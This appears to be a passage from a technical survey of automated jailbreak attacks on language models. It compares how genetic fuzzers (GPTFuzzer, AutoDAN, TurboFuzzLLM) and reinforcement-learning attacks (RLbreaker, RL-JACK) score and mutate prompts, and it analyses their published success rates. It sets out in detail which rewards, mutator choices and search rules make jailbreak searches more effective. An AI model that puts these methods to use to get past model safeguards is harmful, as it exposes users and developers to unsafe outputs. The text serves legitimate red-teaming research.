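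The experiment with the 47 useless seeds gives a rough idea of how much pooling helps when a search starts badly. With these seeds and 50,000 queries, the best five templates from the pooled search succeeded on 93 of the 100 questions, so they must have succeeded on at least 39 of the 46 hard ones, compared with 21 for the single-question searches. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the ample budget, but both modes allowed 500 queries per question. The pooled search had a graded score, but it could also find a template on an easy question and then use it on a hard one, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

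Pooling takes 100 queries per template, so 50,000 queries cover only 500 templates. It also ranks a template that works on many easy questions above one that works on a single question no other template works on.

### AutoDAN and the likelihood of an opening phrase

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, use a fitness that needs no successes at all, the logarithm of the likelihood of an agreeable opening phrase:

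*S* = log *P*(opening | prompt) = Σ log *P*(next word | prompt and the words before it).

Suppose the opening has five tokens (words or parts of words) and the target model gives each a probability of 0.1. The phrase then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and *S* is −11.5. If a mutation raises the probability of one token to 0.2, the phrase's probability doubles and *S* rises to −10.8. The target would refuse both prompts almost every time, so a pass-or-fail search could send thousands of queries without detecting any difference between them.

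AutoDAN keeps the best prompts unchanged and picks parents from the rest with probability proportional to e^*S*. Because *S* is a logarithm, e^*S* is the probability of the opening phrase, so the better prompt in the example is twice as likely to become a parent.

AutoDAN's fitness score is dense, but computing it requires the target model's output probabilities. For that reason, Chen and colleagues call AutoDAN a grey-box attack and did not run it against GPT-3.5. They also reject opening phrases as targets for RL-JACK, because the rest of the response after one is often off topic. AutoDAN also uses a binary check, but only to stop the run once the response contains no refusal phrase.

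Liu and colleagues built two versions of AutoDAN with the same dense fitness. The simpler one recombines whole sentences, and in their example its score soon stopped improving. The other version also searches over individual words, and its score kept improving. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, combines this with the word's score from the previous round, and spreads high-scoring words to other prompts. Since both versions use the same fitness, the simpler one was limited by its search method, and a better signal would not have fixed this.

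### Open Sesame and similarity to a desired opening

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used cosine similarity as the fitness function of a genetic algorithm a year before RLbreaker used it as a reward. The algorithm evolves a suffix, a string of tokens added to every question, and scores each candidate by how similar the response is to a desired opening, averaged over 50 questions. Unlike AutoDAN, it needs only the text of the response.

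Lapid and colleagues compare the response with an agreeable opening, while RLbreaker compares it with a full answer to the question, so RLbreaker's innovation is the reference text rather than the use of similarity. Their final test of success also differs from RLbreaker's. It requires the exact opening phrase and the absence of certain refusal phrases, but doesn't check whether the rest of the response answers the question.

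Averaging over questions makes the fitness score finer but also noisier, because the program draws a new random set of 50 questions for each evaluation. It selects parents by drawing two suffixes and keeping the fitter one, which may have scored higher only because its questions were easier. The search also requires many queries, 100,000 for a population of 20 suffixes over 100 generations.

Later genetic attacks vary this design. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) subtracts the response's similarity to a standard refusal from its similarity to the desired response. If a response that praises detective fiction but withholds the culprit scores 0.6 on both, its fitness is zero, whereas it would be 0.6 if only similarity to the desired response counted. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) evolves combinations of conversational strategies and uses a judge's severity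 rating as the fitness.

*Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* (2024) comes closer to the stereotype of a genetic attack with binary feedback. Its fitness function grades how closely a paraphrase resembles the original question, but its only information about the target model's response comes from a check for refusal keywords. The search can therefore rank two failed paraphrases by their similarity to the question, but not by how close they came to working.

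### A missing memory of mutators

A flat signal and random mutator choice are separate weaknesses. A fuzzer that chooses mutators at random may still measure accurately which prompts are better. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes one such fuzzer, LLM-Fuzzer, which credits each outcome to the parent template and uses this record to choose later templates, but picks each mutation at random.

Suppose half the prompts in a search are long and half are short, and the program has five mutators. Shortening a long prompt or expanding a short one succeeds 10% of the time, and every other combination of mutator and prompt length succeeds 1% of the time.

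| How the program chooses a mutator | Success probability | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.8% | 36 |
| Always the mutator with the best overall record | 5.5% | 18 |
| The best mutator for that kind of prompt | 10% | 10 |

In this invented example, knowing which mutator works best overall halves the search effort, and knowing which works best on each kind of prompt nearly halves it again. The program has to learn these differences from the rewards it also uses to choose seeds, so it can't learn them if every attempt earns the same reward.

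### Adaptive operator selection

Genetic algorithms can have such a memory. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this adaptive operator selection. An operator is any procedure that makes new candidates, such as mutation or crossover. The technique is much older than jailbreak search. *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters* (2020) cites a 1997 paper on a genetic algorithm that adapts the probabilities of three operators.

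*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Automated Operator Portfolio for Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) describes the method's two parts. Credit assignment rewards each operator for its effect on the search, and a selection policy uses those credits to choose the next operator. One policy, probability matching, chooses operators in proportion to their credit, so credits of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give selection probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Another, adaptive pursuit, gradually raises the probability of the operator with the highest credit and keeps the others at a minimum. With a minimum of 10%, the same three operators would end up at 80%, 10% and 10%.

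Operators that help early in a search may be useless later. In *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D*, Sun and Li (2020) therefore treat the choice of operator as a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them, and let the estimated payoffs change over time. An operator's effect may also appear only after several generations. In *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2009) credit operators when the solutions they produce have descendants in later generations.

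*The Road to VEGAS* (2012) bases credit on the candidates' ranks, so rescaling the fitness affects the choice less. This could suit similarity scores, whose absolute values depend on the embedding model.

Software fuzzers have gone through the same development. According to *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025), the fuzzer AFL++ by default gives each of its 32 mutators a fixed probability, whatever program it tests. MOPT uses a genetic algorithm to adjust these probabilities to the program, based on how often each mutator produces an interesting input. SeamFuzz groups similar seeds and learns separate probabilities for each group, as in the last row of the table above.

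### Jailbreak fuzzers that learn which mutator to use

The number of possible mutation sequences grows exponentially with their length (*TEMPLATEFUZZ*, 2026), so fuzzers need a way to favour promising mutations. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to GPTFuzzer for this purpose. It keeps a table with a row for each original template and a column for each mutator, and updates the relevant entry after each mutation. The reward is the share of questions on which the new template succeeded, the same kind of pooled verdict that GPTFuzzer uses.

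Goel and colleagues tested the program on 200 questions with 4,000 queries to GPT-4o, then removed its additions individually and in groups:

| Version | Questions with a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Random mutator choice | 75% |
| GPTFuzzer's method of choosing templates | 72% |
| Neither learned choice of mutators nor learned choice of templates | 76% |
| No new mutators | 54% |
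| No early exit | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |

Learned mutator choice added 23 percentage points with the same judge and number of queries. This figure is probably imprecise, because removing both learned policies reduced performance no more than removing either one alone, and Goel and colleagues rate these policies below their other additions.

The largest gain came from early exit, a rule that abandons a new template after a run of failures on 10% of the questions. This reduces the queries spent on a useless template from 200 to 20. Without the rule, 4,000 queries are enough to test only 20 templates. Much of GPTFuzzer's poor result in this test thus comes from the number of queries needed to compute its pooled score, a problem that neither a denser reward nor a better choice of mutators would solve.

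TurboFuzzLLM's table distinguishes between families of templates but not between questions. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses bandit algorithms to choose among existing jailbreaks. Some versions receive an embedding of the question, so they can favour different jailbreaks for different kinds of question.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the attacker and compared best-of-N sampling with updating the attacker's parameters during the attack on each question. With 120 samples, updating raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. The attacker isn't a fuzzer and has no list of mutators, but the result also suggests that a search benefits from learning how to make new attempts, as well as which old ones to keep.

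### Where the charge against genetic search holds

The statement that genetic search cannot learn is wrong as a general claim. It fits the published systems to different degrees:

| System | Score before the first full success | What the program learns during a run | Weakness that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, one question | Always 0 | Nothing useful | Flat signal and random mutators |
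| GPTFuzzer, many questions | Share of questions | Which templates work | Random mutators |
| AutoDAN | Likelihood of an opening | Which prompts and words score well | No record of mutators |
| Open Sesame | Similarity to an opening | Which suffixes score well | Random token changes |
| TurboFuzzLLM | Share of questions | Which templates work, and which mutators work on each family | No separate record for each kind of question |

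"Full success" here means a prompt that works on every question the search covers.

RLbreaker's remaining advantage over a table like TurboFuzzLLM's is that its policy reads an embedding of the current prompt, while a table has no entries for a new original template. The templates that TurboFuzzLLM found still worked on new questions without further search, together succeeding on at least 95% of 100 questions for each of six target models. RLbreaker appeared a year before TurboFuzzLLM, and Chen and colleagues compared it with two genetic attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, that did not learn which mutators to choose.

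## How similarity to a reference answer becomes a reward

RLbreaker and RL-JACK, two reinforcement-learning attacks that Chen and colleagues released in June 2024, both use the cosine similarity between the target model's response and a full reference answer as the reward. Open Sesame used only an opening phrase as its reference.

### From two texts to one number

Before training begins, an unaligned model answers each training question once and the program stores the answers. Chen and colleagues used 40% of a set of 520 questions for training, so RLbreaker needed about 200 reference answers. Each time the target model responds during training, the program calculates the reward

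*r*ₜ = Φ(*u*ₜ) · Φ(*û*) / (‖Φ(*u*ₜ)‖ ‖Φ(*û*)‖).

Here *u*ₜ is the target model's response at step *t*, *û* is the reference answer to the same question, and Φ is the encoder, a pretrained model that turns text into an embedding. The dot multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the products, and the double bars give an embedding's length. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

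The RLbreaker paper names XLM-RoBERTa as the encoder in its description of the method, but bge-large-en-v1.5 in its experiments. RL-JACK also uses bge-large-en-v1.5, which represents each text as 1,024 numbers.

The same idea can also help make models safer. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses similarity to reference answers as an additional reward for alignment, because collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them takes a lot of resources.

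### What simpler checks miss

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response answers the attacker's question. If the attacker asks for the ending of one detective novel, the ending of another would pass both a keyword check and a classifier trained to detect spoilers. Harm classifiers can likewise pass a harmful response that has nothing to do with the question. If the program instead scores the response by its similarity to a reference answer, the wrong names and events should lower the score.

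The RLbreaker paper also gives examples of other errors. The keyword check rejected a response that opened with a refusal but then answered the question. The harm classifier accepted a chatty reply that promised to help but never supplied the content. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

A judge could check relevance directly by reading the question and the response together. In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues rejected this option for training because it would take too much computation. The agent queries the target model at every step, and each response would need a verdict from a second large model. With a limit of 10,000 queries to the target model, training could require thousands of verdicts. The similarity reward needs about 200 reference answers, written once, and an encoder that takes much less computation to run. Chen and colleagues present it as a substitute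 for a judge and suggest using the judge's score as the reward if someone finds a faster way to obtain it.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose an encoder turns each text into three numbers. The first measures how much the text sounds like a refusal, the second how much it is about crime fiction in general, and the third how much it is about the ending of this novel. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.

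Let the reference answer be (0, 3, 4). A refusal that mentions the ending but declines to reveal it might be (4, 0, 3). The products of the entries are 0, 0 and 12, which add up to 12. Both embeddings have length 5, so the similarity is 12/25, or 0.48. The same calculation for two other responses gives:

| Response | Embedding | Similarity to the reference | Keyword check | Accurate pass-or-fail verdict |
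|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to reveal the ending | (4, 0, 3) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Discusses other crime novels | (0, 5, 0) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Reveals the ending | (0, 4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

An accurate pass-or-fail reward gives the refusal and the off-topic answer the same score. The similarity reward ranks the off-topic answer higher, so the agent has a reason to prefer the mutator that led to it. This helps only if a prompt that gets the model talking about other crime novels is closer than a refused prompt to one that gets it to reveal the ending. The keyword check also scores the two failures differently, but it counts the off-topic answer as a complete success, and a search that stops there never finds the ending.

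Real scores are closer together than the ones in this example. Chen and colleagues found that a plain refusal can score about 0.6 in similarity to a reference answer. The encoder may be part of the reason. According to *bge base en*, the documentation for a smaller model in the same family, similarities between texts mostly fall between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that two texts are alike. BAAI's *bge large en v1.5* (2023), the developer's page for the encoder that RL-JACK uses, describes version 1.5 as an update to ease this problem.

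### The agent's choices

RLbreaker starts each training episode by inserting a question into a template. The encoder turns the resulting prompt into an embedding, which is the state, the information the agent receives before it acts. The agent is a small neural network that assigns a probability to each of five mutators: rephrasing the template, shortening it, expanding it, combining it with another, and generating a similar one. Chen and colleagues took these mutators from GPTFuzzer. The program draws a mutator according to the probabilities, and a separate language model, the helper, applies it. The target model then responds to the new prompt, and the program calculates the reward.

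An episode lasts at most five steps. It ends early if the similarity exceeds 0.7, which the program treats as a success. Chen and colleagues sometimes describe this threshold as part of the reward function, but their algorithm uses it only to end the episode. The agent receives the raw similarity as its reward at every step. The threshold may be one reason some later papers call the reward sparse.

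Choosing among mutators keeps the agent's task small. In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues compare this approach with having an agent write prompts word by word. With a vocabulary of 60,000 words, there are 60,000^10, or about 6 × 10^47, possible ten-word prompts. An agent that chooses among five mutators five times has only 3,125 possible sequences, although the helper can turn one sequence into many different prompts. But the agent can only make the changes on its list.

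The state leaves out the target model's response because responses are long and processing them would take more computation. The agent therefore can't distinguish a flat refusal to the last prompt from a response close to a successful jailbreak. During training, the reward provides that information and gradually changes which mutators the agent selects for different kinds of prompt. Unlike a language model attacker, the agent can't read a response and decide what to fix.

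### Training on raw returns

Both attacks train the agent with a modified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO collects episodes with the current policy, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Moving an action's probability beyond a narrow range, such as 20% above or below its old value, doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. This limits how much one batch of episodes can change the policy.

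The advantage normally comes from subtracting a prediction from the return. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards discounted:

*R* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the response right after the action, *r*₂ the next one, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. A second neural network, the value network, predicts the return from the state. RLbreaker and RL-JACK drop this network and use the return itself as the advantage.

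Suppose the agent is at the last step of an episode and chooses each of the five mutators with equal probability. One leads to an answer that scores 0.9, and the other four lead to refusals that score 0.5. The average is 0.58, so a perfect value network would give the good mutator an advantage of +0.32 and the others −0.08. If raw returns are used as advantages instead, the values are +0.9 and +0.5, so PPO makes any mutator the agent tries more likely, including the bad ones.

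Over many episodes, the agent still learns to favour the good mutator, because that choice is reinforced most strongly and the probabilities must add up to 1. With few episodes, however, the agent may favour a bad mutator just because it happened to try that one more often. Implementations of PPO often reduce this problem by rescaling the advantages within each batch.

Chen and colleagues argue that an inaccurate value network would do more harm than good. The average training reward was higher and more stable without a value network, but they tested this on only one target model, Vicuna-7b, which is relatively easy to jailbreak. Removing the network also saves the computation needed to train it.

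Returns let the agent give an early mutation credit for a later success. If the target model refuses (0.48), then discusses other crime novels (0.60), then reveals the ending (0.96), the returns for the three actions are 1.80, 1.46 and 0.96 when γ is 0.9. The first action gets the most credit even though the model refused in response, which makes sense if that action helped the later ones succeed.

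But five refusals in a row give the first action a return of 1.97, more than in the successful episode, so the agent still has an incentive to prolong episodes, as the theory of shaping predicts. A value network wouldn't remove this incentive, since subtracting a prediction doesn't change which policy earns the most. If γ is 0.7, the first action's return is slightly higher in the successful episode (1.37) than with five refusals (1.33).

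The training rewards alone can't show how much this incentive matters, because an agent could earn similar totals by succeeding more often or by collecting partial credit for longer.

### How RL-JACK differs

The reward formula in RL-JACK is the same, but the search around it differs:

| | RLbreaker | RL-JACK |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an episode | The question inside a template | The question alone |
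| Actions | Five mutators | Ten strategies |
| Similarity that ends a training episode | Above 0.7 | At least 0.75 |
| Judge at test time | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Most attempts per test question | Five steps for each of up to 200–1,000 templates | Five steps with five prompts each |

Seven of RL-JACK's ten strategies put the question in a new setting, and the other three modify the current prompt. If one setting simply replaced another, consecutive prompts could be almost unrelated, and the agent would have little use for what it learned from earlier steps. RL-JACK therefore has the helper merge the new prompt with the old one. If the agent picks the same strategy twice in a row, the helper only paraphrases the current prompt.

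RL-JACK also reduces randomness during training by making the helper always give the same output for the same input. A change in reward is then easier to trace to the agent's choice. At test time, RL-JACK lets the helper's output vary to produce more diverse prompts.

The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.75 depend on the encoder and don't mean that a response is 70% or 75% correct. Chen and colleagues note that changing the encoder requires adjusting the threshold. If refusals score about 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 is only 0.1 above them, and a different encoder could easily put refusals above the threshold or good answers below it.

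### A judge decides at test time

The RLbreaker paper defines the search goal as finding a template that maximizes *K*(*q*, *u*), a measure of whether the response *u* answers the question *q*. Chen and colleagues use the response's similarity to the reference answer as *K* in training and a verdict of 0 or 1 from GPT-4 in testing.

For each test question, RLbreaker picks a template that it generated during training and lets the trained agent, whose policy is now fixed, modify it for up to five steps. GPT-4 checks every response, and the search stops when it judges one successful. If all five steps fail, RLbreaker tries another template, up to a limit that ranges from 200 for the Vicuna models to 1,000 for Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5. RLbreaker also has reference answers for the test questions but uses them only to report an average similarity.

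The dense reward therefore plays no direct part in the search at test time. The agent's only input is the embedding of the current prompt, and the only feedback on the response is the judge's decision to stop or continue. RL-JACK works similarly. At each step its helper writes five prompts, and if GPT-3.5 rejects all five responses, the program picks the next starting point from those prompts at random rather than by similarity. The dense reward can affect the search only through what the agent learned in training and the templates that RLbreaker saved.

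This division protects the results from some of the reward's errors. A policy that learned only to imitate the wording of the reference answers should do badly if the judge is accurate. A valid answer that differs from the reference can still count as a success at test time, even if it earned little reward in training. The two judges apply different standards, however. RL-JACK uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the response is relevant to the question, while RLbreaker uses GPT-4 to check whether the response promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions in reply to the question.

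Using the judge to stop the search also creates more chances for a failure to be recorded as a success. With 200 templates and five steps each, RLbreaker could test 1,000 responses to a single question. If all of them were failures and the judge had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misclassifying each one, the chance of recording a false success would be 63%. In practice, the overall limit of 10,000 queries allows an average of only about 30 responses per test question, which lowers the chance to about 3%. It would be higher for difficult questions, because the search makes more attempts on them.

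## Experiments that compare attacks and compare rewards

RLbreaker beat the genetic attacks GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN on every model its designers compared them on. The attacks differed in many ways besides the reward, so we can't tell from this result how much of the lead came from dense feedback. Ablations, in which researchers replace one part of an attack and keep the rest, give better evidence. A 2026 study gives better evidence still, because its agents trained on the same similarity score, either raw or cut at a threshold.

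### RLbreaker against two genetic attacks

Chen and colleagues took their questions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and tested each attack on questions they had kept out of training. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the share of test questions on which each attack succeeded.

| Target model | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100% | 71.6% | 73.4% |
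| Vicuna-13b | 91.3% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 74.1% | 45.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 52.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 100% | 56.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.9% | 10.3% | Not run |

All six models were superseded long ago, so these rates are of little use for judging current ones. The gaps between attacks are still large enough to need explaining. With about 312 test questions, a rate of 52.5% has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points from the choice of questions, far less than RLbreaker's lead on Llama-2-70b-chat.

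Luck in training is harder to rule out. A reinforcement-learning agent can turn out better or worse depending on which actions it tries early on, so researchers usually train it several times. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, and on the conference's author checklist they marked the question about statistical significance as not applicable.

They also tested the attacks on the 50 questions that a classifier had rated most toxic, and they interpret RLbreaker's lead on these questions as a sign that it handles difficult questions well. On Llama-2-70b-chat, RLbreaker succeeded on 40% of them, compared with 4% for GPTFuzzer and 6% for AutoDAN. On Llama-2-7b-chat, though, it led GPTFuzzer by only 46% to 40%, a difference of three questions.

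Cipher, which does no search, came closest to RLbreaker on GPT-3.5-turbo. It puts each question into a fixed prompt and sends it three times. It succeeded on 30.0% of questions, compared with 36.9% for RLbreaker. A well-designed fixed prompt can evidently work nearly as well against a particular model as an agent trained with a dense reward.

### Differences other than the reward

RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer use the same five kinds of mutator, which makes them the closest pair in the comparison. They still differed in at least five ways:

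| | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during training | Similarity to a reference answer | Verdicts of a harm classifier |
| Choice of mutator | Learned | Random |
| Helper model that applies the mutator | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Starting templates | Up to 200–1,000 per question, saved from training | 77 human-written templates, plus successful mutations |
| Check that stops the search | GPT-4 | The harm classifier |

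RLbreaker led GPTFuzzer by 29 points on Llama-2-7b-chat, and the stopping check explains about two of them. RLbreaker uses GPT-4 both to stop its search and to measure its success. A search that stops at the first response its own classifier accepts will sometimes stop on a response that GPT-4 rejects. This difference could have favoured RLbreaker, so Chen and colleagues reran the other attacks on the same model with GPT-4 as the stopping check. GPTFuzzer rose from 45.0% to 46.9%, and AutoDAN from 45.9% to 48.4%. GCG, which uses the target model's gradients to choose tokens, gained the most, rising from 50.3% to 57.8%.

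RLbreaker's success rate didn't change significantly when Chen and colleagues switched its helper model to Llama-2-7b-chat, the one GPTFuzzer uses. The helper mattered more in a similar test of their other attack, RL-JACK. Replacing Vicuna-13b with GPT-3.5-turbo lowered the share of responses without refusal phrases from 89.7% to 68.8% when the target was Vicuna-7b, and from 55.4% to 41.3% when it was Llama-2-7b-chat. These drops of 14 to 21 percentage points are as large as some of the gaps between attacks, although Chen and colleagues conclude that RL-JACK doesn't depend heavily on its helper.

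The attacks also differed in their ability to get past a perplexity filter, an ability that no reward measured. Perplexity rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model, and the filter rejects prompts that score too high. With the filter in front of Llama-2-7b-chat, AutoDAN's success rate fell to zero and GPTFuzzer's to 30.3%, while RLbreaker's fell only to 69.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute RLbreaker's result to the natural wording of its prompts. The similarity reward scores only responses, so the agent had no direct incentive to make prompts read naturally.

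RLbreaker's supply of starting templates may have given it a larger advantage. Chen and colleagues note that trying more templates makes the attack more potent but slower. They don't report a test in which GPTFuzzer starts from the templates that RLbreaker saved, which would show how much of RLbreaker's lead comes from them.

The limit of 10,000 queries applied to every attack, and for RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer it covered training as well as testing. The two attacks took about equally long (704 and 729 minutes on Llama-2-70b-chat). But the limit may have disadvantaged GPTFuzzer, whose designers had allowed it 50,000 queries, by ending its search well before it stopped improving.

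AutoDAN had a different disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues ran its simpler version, which is limited by its search method. That version also has a dense fitness function, so its losses to RLbreaker would not be evidence against sparse rewards even without this limitation.

### One set of responses, two judges

The size of the gaps also depends on the judge. The RLbreaker and RL-JACK papers probably scored the same GPTFuzzer responses from GPT-3.5-turbo, since both report the same average similarity (0.6856) and the same rate of responses without refusal phrases (21.56%). The success rate was 10.3% in the RLbreaker paper, which used GPT-4 as the judge, and 59.7% in the RL-JACK paper, which used GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, GPTFuzzer also scored higher than RL-JACK, which reached 54.1%.

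Other figures in the two papers are hard to interpret. On Llama-2-7b-chat, both papers report the same judged success rates, to four decimal places, for GPTFuzzer, Cipher and PAIR, an attack in which a helper model revises each prompt after reading the response. But the papers used different judges and reported different average similarities. One paper may have reused figures from the other, in which case it is unclear which judge produced them.

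### Replacing the agent or the reward

Ablations avoid most of these problems because they change only one part of the attack. Chen and colleagues tested several ablations of RLbreaker on Llama-2-7b-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo. Judged success fell notably when a random agent chose the mutators, and it also fell when Vicuna-13b chose them. In another ablation, they kept the trained agent but trained it with the keyword reward, a binary check for refusal phrases, and judged success fell as well.

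RL-JACK's ablations are similar, and Chen and colleagues give exact figures for them. Success here means a response without refusal phrases:

| Version of RL-JACK | Success on Vicuna-7b | Success on Llama-2-70b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Keyword reward | 69.7% | 40.3% |
| Language model as agent | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Random agent | 2.0% | 0% |
| Agent that adds single tokens | 0% | 0% |

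The last row is weak evidence about rewards, since that agent had different actions as well as a keyword reward. The language-model agent had more information than the trained one, including the target model's responses and a history of earlier attempts. Its poor result suggests that Vicuna-13b, a weak model by current standards, couldn't use that information without training.

Replacing the trained agent with a random one tests whether the policy learned anything useful. The drop in performance suggests that it did, and the policy must have learned this from the similarity reward. The experiment doesn't show that the reward had to be dense, since an agent trained on an accurate pass-or-fail reward might also have beaten random choice.

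The random agent's scores are also surprisingly low. With ten strategies and five steps per question, it uses any given strategy at least once on 41% of questions. If the full attack worked by finding the one right strategy for each question, random choice should have succeeded on about 37% of questions for Vicuna-7b. If it needed two particular strategies in the right order, the expected rate would be about 7%, and with three it would be below 1%. The observed 2% could mean that success usually takes a sequence of strategies, which is where a learned policy helps most, or it could reflect some other difference in set-up. The random agent's responses had an average similarity of about 0.50 to the reference answers, below the 0.6 that Chen and colleagues give for a plain refusal.

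The keyword ablation tests the reward most directly, but it changes the reward's accuracy as well as its density. In RLbreaker's version, where GPT-4 judged the outcome, the agent trained on the keyword reward may have done worse because it learned to get off-topic answers, which would be a problem with the reward's accuracy rather than its density.

RL-JACK's version partly separates these explanations, because it measures success with the same keyword check that served as the reward. The keyword agent was trained on this measure and still scored 20 points lower on Vicuna-7b and 22 points lower on Llama-2-70b-chat. A shortage of useful feedback can explain this gap, but off-topic answers can't, because the check accepts them. The gap was also larger in relative terms on Llama-2-70b-chat (36%, compared with 22% on Vicuna-7b), as expected if the Llama model's more frequent refusals left the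 keyword agent with fewer rewards.

This is the best evidence in the 2024 papers that the graded score itself helped, but it is limited. It covers two models and has no error bars, and GPT-3.5's output still determined when each test search stopped. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the keyword agent received a reward early in training, so we can't tell whether its reward was sparse as well as binary.

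RLbreaker's success hardly changed when the threshold that ends a training episode varied from 0.65 to 0.80, or when a different encoder measured similarity. The attack evidently doesn't depend on one particular similarity scale. None of these tests replaced the raw similarity reward with a thresholded one, which would have changed the reward's density while keeping the same underlying measure.

### The same similarity, raw or cut at 0.7

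Mohammedalamen and colleagues, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, ran that comparison in May 2026. They rebuilt RLbreaker with its five mutators, human-written seeds and encoder, and used an unaligned Vicuna model to write the reference answers. The dense reward was the raw similarity, and the sparse reward applied the 0.7 cutoff to that similarity.

The targets were four open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They are newer than the models in the 2024 tests but very small, so results on them may not carry over to large commercial models. The agent attacked them using 20 questions from AdvBench. The researchers trained the agent five times for each reward, with different random seeds (numbers that fix the program's random choices), and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the five runs. They also measured how often the unmodified questions succeeded, a control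 they found missing from earlier work.

| Target model | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Dense minus sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) | +4.4 (−1.7 to 10.5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) | −16.7 (−22.9 to −10.5) |
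| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) | −9.8 (−14.9 to −4.7) |

The last column is not in the paper. Its intervals combine the widths of the two published intervals, assuming the runs were independent, so they are approximate. Intervals from only five runs also tend to be too narrow.

The dense reward did better on the two Llama models, and the sparse reward did better on the other two by larger and clearer margins. The dense reward's lead on Llama-3.2-1B could be due to chance, and its lead on Llama-3.2-3B is barely distinguishable from chance. The average success rate across the four models was 46.5% with the sparse reward and 42.0% with the dense reward.

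Dense rewards produced steadier results than sparse rewards, with confidence intervals about a quarter to half as wide. That would help someone who can do only one training run. But five agents that all learned little would also get similar scores, so steadier results don't necessarily mean better learning.

The measure of success favours the sparse reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues count a response as successful if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal phrase. The sparse agent therefore trained on almost the same test used to evaluate it, while the dense agent also received reward for near misses. The researchers didn't use a judge, because they consider language-model judges unreliable on adversarial material, so the study shows which reward produces more responses that pass this test, but not which produces more real jailbreaks.

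This advantage can't fully explain the results on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya, because the dense agent also had lower average similarity, which the dense reward is supposed to raise. On Qwen3-4B, the dense agent reached 0.57 and the sparse agent 0.65. On Tiny-aya, the figures were 0.66 and 0.68. Similarly, RL-JACK's keyword agent had done worse on the keyword check.

### Whether dense rewards help when success is rare

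Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward did worse on the Llama models because these models refuse more often, which leaves the agent with too little feedback. On models that are easier to attack, the agent gets plenty of feedback, and a dense reward may make it less effective if similarity doesn't predict true success well.

The second part of this explanation fits the data badly. The study derives its measure of success from the same similarity, so average similarity and success rate should mostly rise together. If the dense agent had pursued similarity at the expense of success, it should at least have achieved higher average similarity, but it did not.

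The part about rare success is more plausible, and the theory of sparse rewards supports it, but the unattacked success rates don't fit it. Qwen3-4B answered 16.3% of the unmodified questions, fewer than Llama-3.2-3B (25.0%) and about as many as Llama-3.2-1B (13.8%). By this measure Qwen3-4B was among the harder targets, yet the sparse reward had its largest lead on that model.

Success rates after training fit better, since both rewards did worse on the Llama models than on the other two. But those rates depend partly on the rewards being tested. The success rate of an untrained agent using the same templates would be a better predictor, because it determines how much feedback the sparse agent gets at first. The old templates could raise that rate on Qwen3-4B and lower it on a Llama model that had learned to refuse them.

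All the unattacked rates are high enough to give a search some successes to learn from. If each prompt succeeds with a probability of 13.8%, independently of the others, an agent gets at least one success in about half of its five-step episodes. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a setting where early successes are much rarer. Its attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning, and the targets refuse nearly all their early prompts, which therefore receive no reward. To address this, the paper trains the attacker on a series of target models. A denser reward could help far more in that setting than it did on the Llama models, where the gain was four points.

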